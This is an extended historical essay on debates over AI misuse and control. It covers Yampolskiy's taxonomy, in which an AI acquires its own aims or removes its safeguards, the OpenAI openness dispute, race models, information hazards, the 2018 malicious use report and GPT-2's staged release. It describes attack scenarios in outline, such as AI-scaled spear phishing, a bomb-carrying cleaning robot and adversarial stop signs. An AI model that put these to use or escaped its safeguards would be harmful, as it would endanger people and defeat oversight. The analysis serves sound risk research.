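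Agar argued that computers had always been tools and that people supplied the agency. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not plan a trip to a city it had named in an answer. AI agents can now plan trips, though they gained such abilities gradually, as Agar expected. If he was right about control, much of the remaining danger would come from the people who own the tools.

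Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, worried about superintelligence but ranked its dangers differently. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classified the ways an AI could become dangerous by their cause and by whether they occur before or after its release.

| Cause | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate action | A military builds an autonomous weapon, or an insider sabotages a project | A hacker takes over a safe system |
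| Mistake | Designers choose the wrong goals | The system misunderstands a command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source | A cosmic ray changes part of the system's memory |
| The AI's own development | A self-improving AI acquires aims of its own | A more advanced one removes its safeguards |

Most AI safety researchers were studying the risks of poorly designed AI. Yampolskiy argued that the most important problem was people who design AI to be malevolent. They could deliberately include every other kind of fault, so he considered their machines the most dangerous and the hardest to defend against. He added that critics who dismissed AI risk as an avoidable side effect of bad engineering had no answer to someone who intended the harm.

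Yampolskiy also imagined the Islamic State correctly designing an AI to enforce its version of religious law, whereas Yudkowsky's terrorist programmers lose control of their machine and destroy what they meant to promote. Much of their disagreement is about whether anyone is likely to solve the control problem before building such a machine.

Yampolskiy's argument about combined faults concerns how bad a malevolent AI could be. It does not show that one is likely, or that it would be worse than an accident that also killed everyone. In *Fighting malevolent AI* (The Conversation, 2016), he called a rebellion by self-aware machines perhaps the least likely danger. He thought deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and effects of the environment were all much more likely, but that does not imply that deliberate acts are more likely than mistakes.

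The psychologist Steven Pinker also thought a deliberate attack was improbable. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he listed what an evil genius would need to build an army of murderous robots. The genius would have to desire pointless mass murder, have great technical talent, recruit loyal and competent helpers, keep the plan secret, and avoid both detection and bad luck. Each requirement makes success less likely.

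Pinker's reasoning is strongest when applied to people who have to build everything themselves. Yampolskiy expected developers to sell AI that users would only have to give goals, so those users wouldn't need technical genius or most of the helpers.

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) argued that AI safety researchers should study malevolent AI openly, as computer security researchers do when they publish work on attacks as well as defences. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought this exchange made computer systems safer. The comparison has limits, because a software company can often repair a weakness soon after somebody reports it, but a superintelligence might be impossible to repair once someone had released it.

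### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Bostrom's institute, later put numbers on the ranking. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He estimated the total risk from all sources at about 1 in 6, so unaligned AI made up more than half of it.

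Ord presented these figures as rough personal judgements and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe from AI is about three times his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, so an error of that size could mean the two dangers are equally likely.

The two figures also do not neatly separate misalignment from misuse. Ord's discussion of engineered pandemics covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and neither figure covers a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence. Ord ranked unaligned AI above the kind of biological disaster a malicious person might cause, but we cannot tell from the figures how he would rank it against every misuse of AI.

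In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discussed how the risks had changed. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the most impressive AI systems were agents that learned to win games by trial and error. Language models had since taken the lead, which gave him some hope because they learn from human writing, and that writing contains much about human values. He was also concerned that the leading companies had begun to race one another.

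## The dispute over open AI research (2015–2017): reasons not to present AI as a weapon

Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that misuse was a smaller or less urgent problem than control. But how much writers say about a danger also depends on the effect they expect their words to have. Someone who thought AI would make a devastating weapon might avoid saying so, for fear of attracting an army's interest or making rival laboratories hurry. A writer's silence about misuse is therefore weak evidence that they thought it unlikely.

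Some of these strategic considerations became public after December 2015, when a new organisation proposed to protect people from the misuse of AI by giving it to everyone.

### OpenAI and Dr. Evil

OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Its founding statement, reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills, distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, contains the same wording. The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits the word "safely".

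In an email to Musk that May, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

In public, the co-chairs talked about misuse. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have a superpower. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, and Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because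 nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The blogger Scott Alexander replied six days after the announcement in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a group of rich and clever people in 1920 who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They design a bomb that anyone can build from Model T car parts and post the instructions to every household. If the builder makes a small mistake, the bomb destroys a hemisphere. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

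Alexander thought Levy and the co-chairs were discussing superintelligence as if it were a microwave oven. He wrote that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy", because any usable control over the first one was more than people had a right to expect.

Alexander proposed two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral intends no harm, but he doesn't worry about this danger and wants to finish first. He will win any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. Alexander had hoped the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person with a large enough computer decides for everybody when the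 AI is switched on.

This argument depends on how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control. Alexander accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, many people will have AIs of similar ability, and the main worry will be who controls them. OpenAI's plan makes the most sense in that case. He also accepted that if an AI could outgrow the US military very quickly and still do what its owner wished, people would have to worry about Dr. Evil. But he took this as a further reason not to give Dr. Evil the research. Open research protects people from a monopolist only if they have time to use it.

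Alexander was less convincing when he dismissed the danger of monopoly. He expected the government to break up any company that grew too powerful, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft, but breaking up companies offers no protection from a government that itself misuses AI. He also wrote that Google taking over the world did not belong on the same scale as the likely destruction of the human race, but a permanent tyranny might belong on that scale under Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

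Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about corporate power in 2003, disputed Alexander's essay in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and called for overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. AI safety researchers also disagreed among themselves, as Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016). She thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create advanced AI and choose its values.

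### A private reply

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. He wrote that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. The exchange became public through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and the newsletter Internal Tech Emails published it as *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026).

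Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised Alexander's argument for Musk and did not dispute it. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

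OpenAI (2024) quoted these emails to show that Musk had understood the mission did not require the company to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its quotation stops just before the words about recruitment.

The emails show that three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's research director was privately willing to stop sharing the science at the stage when Alexander thought sharing would be most dangerous. The interviews had given the public little sign of this. The founders may still have sincerely feared concentrated power, since people can have several reasons for one policy. OpenAI later became less open, and in 2019 it at first withheld the full version of a language model. Hassabis was not a neutral critic either, because Altman had wanted somebody to beat Hassabis's employer.

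### Bostrom's two problems

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) was the first long academic treatment of the dispute. Bostrom judged openness by its effect on the control problem and on what he called the "political problem", which was how to get the people and institutions that AI empowers to use it for the common good. The political problem includes malicious and selfish owners.

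Bostrom thought openness would make the control problem harder by shrinking the leading laboratory's head start. If making an AI safe takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the system is finished, a laboratory with a year's lead can stop to do the work and still be ahead, but a less careful competitor would overtake one with only a month's lead. A long lead would also be necessary if a safe AI ran a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, because only a laboratory far ahead could use the slower system without being overtaken.

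On the political problem, Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness would make it less likely that one developer monopolised the benefits of AI. But he described an exception. If computers are already powerful enough and only ideas are missing, openness would help a small, unknown team to gain control of the future. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lone researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding any one key idea within a certain time, and ten researchers working together have a 65 per cent chance. If an AI requires three such ideas, the lone researcher's chance of building it is 1 in 1,000 and the group's is 28 per cent, or about 276 times as high. If open research has already supplied two of the ideas, the chances are 10 and 65 per cent, so the group is only six and a half times as likely to succeed.

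Bostrom also doubted Altman's claim that many AIs would keep one another in check. He observed that the existence of many competing humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Laboratories that used the same published code might also build AIs with the same flaw. And if some technology, such as an engineered microorganism, made destruction easy and defence difficult, someone in a world with many independent powers would probably release it sooner or later. Wide access could therefore increase misuse as well as prevent it.

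He favoured openness about safety methods. He also favoured openness about a project's goals and governance, because competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to rush. But openness about code and science seemed harmful to him near the end of the race, at least from the perspective of someone mainly concerned with existential risk. Someone who cared mostly about people now alive might judge it more favourably, because it could bring the benefits of AI sooner and spread them more widely.

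Openness was less risky early on, because early results would have spread anyway by the time they became dangerous. But Bostrom pointed out that if a laboratory can stop sharing later, people cannot rely on its current openness to guarantee them a share in advanced AI. Sutskever's plan had this weakness, since it kept the recruitment advantage of openness but gave up much of the protection against monopoly that Musk had advertised.

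### A race between laboratories

A formal model of competition that Bostrom had helped build explains why he gave so much weight to a laboratory's lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

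The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two laboratories, the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the rival 1.2, their enmity is 1, and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.7. The rival could beat that with a safety level just below 0.5, which would give it a nearly even chance of a working AI, whereas losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can remove this temptation only by cutting its safety to 0.3, because the rival would then have to abandon every precaution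 to catch up. At that safety level, the leader wins but has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. The rival could still win by taking more risk, but its expected gain would be no greater than if it let the leader win.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, with *µ* set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

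| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% |

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised that knowing a rival's capability made the race more dangerous. At an enmity of 1, a laboratory with a capability of 1.5 that knows nothing about its rival would accept a 25 per cent chance of disaster. It would accept 70 per cent if it learned that the rival was at 1.2, but if it learned that the rival was at 0.4, it could take every precaution and still win. Knowledge increases the average risk because close races raise it more than distant ones lower it.

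The finding is less general than it sounds. In the model, complete ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but when both *µ* and enmity are low, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. With *µ* at 0.4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 73 per cent in the first case and 82 per cent in the second.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck, so a small lead raises a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are nearly decisive. Their historical example is the Manhattan Project, which the US government continued partly because it did not know how far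 Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

No team in the 2013 model is malicious. Each wants a working AI, and the model can represent fear of misuse only as enmity, when a team expects a rival to use a working AI against it. People who worry about control therefore have a reason to be careful about describing AI as a weapon. If two laboratories or governments come to believe that the other's success means conquest, enmity rises toward 1 and both cut their precautions. Armstrong and his colleagues did not discuss the effect of describing AI as a weapon, but they recommended reducing enmity by building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

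In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of an AI race could be harmful, as well as the race itself, for example by encouraging developers to neglect safety. They also looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation.

### Drawing attention to a weapon

Talk of AI as a weapon can reach people who have not yet thought of starting an AI project, as well as rivals who already have one. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. It may also be just an idea, such as using a fission reaction to power a bomb, because a capable developer can work out the rest.

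An "attention hazard" arises when drawing attention to already published facts helps an attacker. Attackers have to search for a good method among countless ways of doing harm. Bostrom wrote that experts who talk constantly about defending against viruses may signal that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. The better defenders identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

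An essay on how a dictator might conquer the world with an obedient superintelligence could persuade a defence ministry to start a programme to build one, even if the essay contained no technical secrets. A warning that the machine would kill its owner would encourage the ministry much less, although it would also draw attention to how powerful the machine would be.

Bostrom did not recommend silence in general. He catalogued these harms without estimating how common they were or weighing them against the benefits of information. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion of an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

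A forum post from late 2022, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, went much further. It defines an "exfohazard" as information that leads to bad outcomes if a large part of society knows it. It then supposes that somebody has solved the control problem. By the orthogonality thesis, a method that can aim an AI at universal flourishing can also aim it at any other goal.

The author then argues that specifying a perfect world to an AI would take an enormous amount of information, and that specifying a hell would take about as much. Builders with crude tools could therefore produce neither, and their AI would pursue some arbitrary goal and kill everyone quickly. Only builders with excellent tools could choose between the two, and the author thinks most governments, companies and ordinary people would choose badly, perhaps so badly that extinction would be better.

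The post advises people to "shut up about some aspects of the problem". Campaigners may tell politicians and the public that more capable AI is dangerous, but should not make them understand that whoever controls it could choose the future. The author thinks that decision should go to a small group of altruistic people, probably from the author's own community, and admits that this feels like being a supervillain. One commenter objected that a single moment of total control is itself what should be prevented. Bostrom had remarked in 2016 that most groups probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful about safety, whether or not they are.

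This author wants people to keep quiet about misuse because he or she fears it intensely. Anyone who judged the author's beliefs by the recommended public message would wrongly conclude that the author considers misuse the lesser risk.

### Stated motives and inferred ones

The forum author explicitly gives a motive for silence, but wrote the post years after the founding texts and represents only one person's view. Sutskever also stated his recruitment motive himself, although it concerned publishing research, not describing weapons. Yudkowsky explained in 2004 why he disliked questions about al-Qaeda, but did not mention fearing that he would give terrorists ideas.

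Yudkowsky or Bostrom may have played down AI as a weapon to avoid attracting military interest, but this is an inference. Bostrom's work on information hazards and AI races shows that he understood the reasoning for doing so. In his paper on openness, he described people who might disclose AI capabilities only to chosen audiences, though he did not endorse the practice.

It is hard to believe that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had a policy of silence about misuse, because both published on it. Yudkowsky wrote about rogue states in 2001 and Bostrom about the theft of AI projects in 2014, and Bostrom's openness paper also mentions terrorists, cyberattacks and regimes that hunt dissidents. A wish to avoid a race may have influenced how they wrote, but their arguments about control are enough to explain why they believed misuse was secondary.

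### Whether silence would have worked

Critics of such caution can say that it left governments unprepared and did not prevent a race. The second criticism has stronger evidence. By 2017, Vladimir Putin had said publicly that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". OpenAI had also become a credible competitor to DeepMind. The forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that this competition made DeepMind more dangerous, and that OpenAI's published results made it easier for less careful competitors to appear.

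Warnings about control did not discourage these competitors. Alexander noted with dismay that some people behind OpenAI had read Bostrom and were deeply concerned about AI risk. Altman had concluded that if nobody could stop AI, somebody better than Google should build it. A warning meant to make people cautious can persuade each of them that the technology is too dangerous to leave to the others.

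More talk about weapons might not have done any better, since it might have brought governments into the race earlier. A few writers at small institutes also didn't determine what defence ministries knew. But Bostrom thought that openness about what AI could do, as distinct from how to build it, would help societies plan. It would also let a government see when to take control of a leading project, which could be good or bad depending on the government.

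The forum author's advice would prevent some of that planning. An official who hears only that AI is dangerous may slow its development but has no reason to write rules about who may command an obedient AI.

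## The malicious use report (2018) and the staged release of GPT-2 (2019)

Writers on AI risk had said little about AI as a weapon, but some of their own institutes were soon discussing the subject openly. On 19 and 20 February 2017, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and two Cambridge research centres held a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". A year later, 26 authors from 14 institutions published a report that grew out of the workshop, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). They asked how people could forecast, prevent and limit deliberate harm done with AI.

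Several contributors came from the circle that had put control first. Armstrong, who had modelled races between laboratories, attended the workshop, and so did Drexler and Ord. Yampolskiy, who already considered malevolent design the most important problem, co-wrote the report. Others worked at OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the security company Endgame. The contributors thought researchers had paid too little attention to malicious use, but did not argue that it was a greater danger than losing control of a superintelligence.

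### Two cleaning robots

Dario Amodei, one of the OpenAI researchers who co-wrote the malicious use report, had already helped to write an influential paper on accidents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University also contributed to both works.

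The paper's main example, an imaginary robot that cleans an office, illustrates five research problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to work and its designers left vases out of its objective. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. It might throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask people about every object it picks up. While experimenting with ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

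The vase and the disabled vision are small versions of the control problem, since the robot does what its designers specified and not what they meant. Bostrom had described the same kind of mistake in a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing accidents did not require such extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and they preferred problems that researchers could study with the machine learning systems of the day. They supported work on security and policy but treated it as a separate subject, so *Concrete Problems* applied the founders' worry to ordinary machines and left out malicious use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for difficulties that the original classification does not adequately cover.

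The 2018 report also has a cleaning robot. In one scenario Brundage and colleagues invented, somebody pays cash for a robot of the same make that a government ministry uses and hides a bomb inside. The robot enters the ministry's underground car park at night, follows the ministry's own robots into a service lift and parks beside them. On the day of the attack, it collects litter and sweeps corridors until it recognises the finance minister, then drives up to her and explodes.

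This robot has not malfunctioned, so solving all five problems in the 2016 paper would not have saved the minister. Better navigation and more accurate face recognition would make the robot more effective at killing its target.

### How AI would help attackers

Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. They looked at cases where a person or organisation uses AI, or tampers with someone else's AI, to undermine another's security.

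"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) began with the features of AI that matter to an attacker. The same technology can serve good and bad ends, and a drone that delivers parcels may differ little from one that delivers explosives. A trained system can do some jobs faster or more cheaply than a person, and may do some better than any human. Its owner can also run extra copies to do more of the work. AI puts distance between attackers and victims, so an assassin need not be present or look at the person who dies. Software and research findings spread quickly, and researchers often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. AI systems also have weaknesses. Changing a few pixels in an image of a stop sign may cause a self-driving car to misread a sign that any human driver would recognise.

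The authors expected three effects. AI would expand existing threats, create new ones and change the character of a typical attack.

The malicious use report's main example of an expanded threat is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that appears trustworthy to get money or information. In spear phishing, the criminal researches the victim and writes a personal message, perhaps posing as a colleague. This works better but takes skilled labour. To use invented figures, a criminal who sends a million identical emails and fools one reader in 20,000 gets 50 victims. One who spends an hour on each personal message and fools one reader in ten gets four victims in a 40-hour week. If software could research and write a million personal messages that fooled even one reader in a hundred, the criminal would get 10,000 victims. Attackers would no longer have to choose between quality and quantity,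 and they would target people who had never been worth an hour's work.

New threats include attacks that people could not carry out unaided. Few people can imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, and no team could choose the flight path of every drone in a large swarm. Defenders who adopt AI may also expose themselves to tricks like the altered stop sign. If a single server directs many vehicles or weapons, one successful attack could make them all fail at once.

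*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. A swarm of drones with facial recognition, for example, could kill particular members of a crowd, whereas a bomb would kill whoever was nearby.

Joy feared in 2000 that individuals with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction. Brundage and colleagues also worried about individuals and small groups with very unusual aims, but mostly expected them to do less damage. They thought the largest attacks, such as one on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, were the least likely, because governments and large companies would buy the best defences. Small firms, poor states and private individuals would have less protection.

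### Forecasts and what followed

The report divides attacks into digital, physical and political, although a single attack can be more than one of these. A hacker might crash a car, for example, or a government might use surveillance drones to suppress protest. Brundage and colleagues meant their scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might never happen. But they also made general predictions, some of which have since come true.

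In the digital domain, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that AI would speed up the discovery of software flaws. This was far from established in early 2018. Its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and the program that won a 2016 US government hacking contest had done poorly against human experts. In the report's scenario, automated tools first make large companies and some governments more secure. A year or two later, criminals adopt the tools and hold tens of millions of people's phones and laptops to ransom for €300 each.

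In the political domain, Brundage and colleagues predicted highly realistic videos of leaders making inflammatory remarks they had never made. They noted that face-swapped videos, or "deepfakes", had begun to spread while they were writing. They also thought software might write fake news stories, as it already wrote routine financial and sports reports. Within two years, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was producing news articles that most readers in one test found credible, though a person had helped select the articles.

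Brundage and colleagues were also right that new AI techniques would be hard to contain, as the history of GPT-2 shows. They expected more limits on access to powerful AI and on its misuse. OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 in 2019 fits this forecast. So do the safeguards that several companies added to new models in 2025 out of concern about biological and chemical weapons, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Biological weapons appear in none of the 2018 report's scenarios, although they later became a central subject of misuse testing. Brundage and colleagues mentioned biology mainly as a field with useful experience of managing dangerous research.

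### What the authors left out

Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded mass unemployment, wars that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast, and competition that leads developers to neglect safety, although they considered these dangers real and important.

Some people at the workshop thought the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in the organisations that control it. The report excluded this too, except where a government or company uses AI directly against people, for instance to identify dissidents. It therefore barely covered the form of misuse that Bostrom had taken most seriously, in which a small group rules the world through an obedient superintelligence. Such a machine also fell outside the report's five-year horizon.

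The report's conclusion briefly considers the longer term. Citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the authors wrote that intelligent systems can serve a range of goals, and that powerful ones might one day have a "just add your own goals" property. Someone with little expertise could then hack or build such a system and direct it to do unprecedented damage.

Bostrom had argued that because intelligence and goals are independent, a superintelligence might easily end up with a goal its makers never wanted. In the 2018 report, the same independence means that a malicious person could choose the goal. Both conclusions can be true, but a malicious person can choose the goal only if somebody has made goals easy to set, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom considered the hardest part of the problem.

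### Recommendations and a warning about excuses

Brundage and colleagues made four general recommendations:

- policymakers should work closely with technical researchers
- AI researchers should take possible misuse seriously when they choose and publish their work
- the field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience, such as computer security
- more kinds of people should join the discussion, including businesses, ethicists and the general public

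The first two recommendations were meant to prevent a vicious circle. Policymakers who did not understand AI might write bad rules, and researchers who feared bad rules or damage to their field's reputation might avoid talking about misuse. One practice worth borrowing was "red teaming", in which an organisation asks experts to attack its systems to find and repair their weaknesses.

These proposals are mild, and the authors said they mainly wanted to draw attention to subjects for further study. They were more specific about openness, suggesting that researchers might assess the risks of a result before publishing it, share it only with trusted organisations, or let customers use a system over the internet without giving them a copy.

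"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also warned that a company might abuse its advice by citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when it really wanted to protect its commercial position. The report asked anyone who restricted publication to explain the reasons publicly, so that outsiders could judge them.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

A year later, OpenAI restricted the release of its language model GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. Seven researchers announced the model in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Three of them, Brundage, Amodei and Jack Clark, had also worked on the malicious use report. A fourth, Sutskever, had told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as AI advanced.

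GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Given an opening sentence, it could write several coherent paragraphs in a matching style. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit. It could do much worse on technical subjects.

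OpenAI withheld the full model, the training text and the training code, and published a much smaller version with a technical paper. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It also mentioned biased language, which differs from these misuses because a well-meaning user can produce it without noticing.

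OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure that it was right.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each. Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model on 5 November.

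| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so both sets of numbers appear in accounts of the release.

### What nine months of study found

OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers under a legal agreement while holding them back from public release. It published the results in a technical report in August and updated them in November.

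Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group judged the model's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. The researchers wanted to imitate a real disinformation campaign, so a person selected some of the articles from the model's output. The result therefore shows what a propagandist could do with GPT-2, but overstates how credible its articles would be without human selection.

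The Cornell researchers also compared different sizes of GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the full model an average credibility score of 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI said the small difference between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the full one.

This was reasonable for a single decision, because the 774-million version was already public and withholding the full model would have prevented little extra deception. As a general rule it is risky, because a developer who compares each model only with the last one released can greatly increase the potential for misuse in small steps without ever deciding that the total increase is acceptable.

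Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a smaller collection of chosen texts, to produce versions that could write propaganda for white supremacism, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The experiment showed that such misuse was possible, but not that extremists wanted the help or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

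OpenAI also built a program to recognise text written by the full model, and it detected about 95 per cent of it. Even so, most of the posts it flagged on a website could be by people. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts, and the detector caught 95 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9,500 posts by GPT-2 and 49,500 by people, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. At that level, only about one flag in 11 would be wrong. The company published the detector to help other researchers, although it acknowledged that this would also help people evade it.

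After nine months, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. The danger may have been small, the misuse may have gone unnoticed, or the versions available before November may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent.

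### Other laboratories catch up

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the full GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, but other groups released larger ones between August and November.

Some laboratories that built models like OpenAI's were also cautious about releasing them. The software company Hugging Face decided not to release a large version of GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar system that wrote news articles. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and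 Grover.

OpenAI's delay gained some time only because other organisations able to build a similar model also chose to wait. Any of them could have cut that time short at any point by releasing its own.

### Publicity, harm to research or rehearsal

OpenAI's decision in February had immediately caused an argument. The Gradient's essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes heated debate on Twitter and Reddit and a wave of news stories about research that was "too dangerous to release". Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted this attention.

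OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 gave critics some grounds for saying the danger was exaggerated. OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand, though it said so and thought them fairly representative. The harms it listed were serious but familiar, and spammers and trolls had been causing them for years without language models. GPT-2 also made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water, and a newspaper reader could easily have thought it much more dangerous than it was.

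It is harder to show that publicity was the motive. OpenAI had said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and it explained its reasons publicly, as the malicious use report had recommended. Commercial secrecy is also an unlikely explanation, because the company gave away the full model nine months later. OpenAI could have enjoyed the publicity for a decision it made for other reasons, and outsiders had no way to measure how much publicity influenced that decision.

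The complaint about research is stronger. Anyone who wanted to study the full model's flaws or develop defences against it needed a partnership with OpenAI or the money and skill to build a copy. The restriction therefore affected honest researchers with small budgets more than it affected a government intelligence agency. Brundage and colleagues had mentioned this drawback when they discussed letting people use a system without giving them a copy.

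*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) appeared on the machine learning site fast.ai the day after the announcement. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but made a case for release because, in their view, that side had received little thoughtful discussion. The post also discusses the 2018 report's recommendation to involve more kinds of experts in such decisions.

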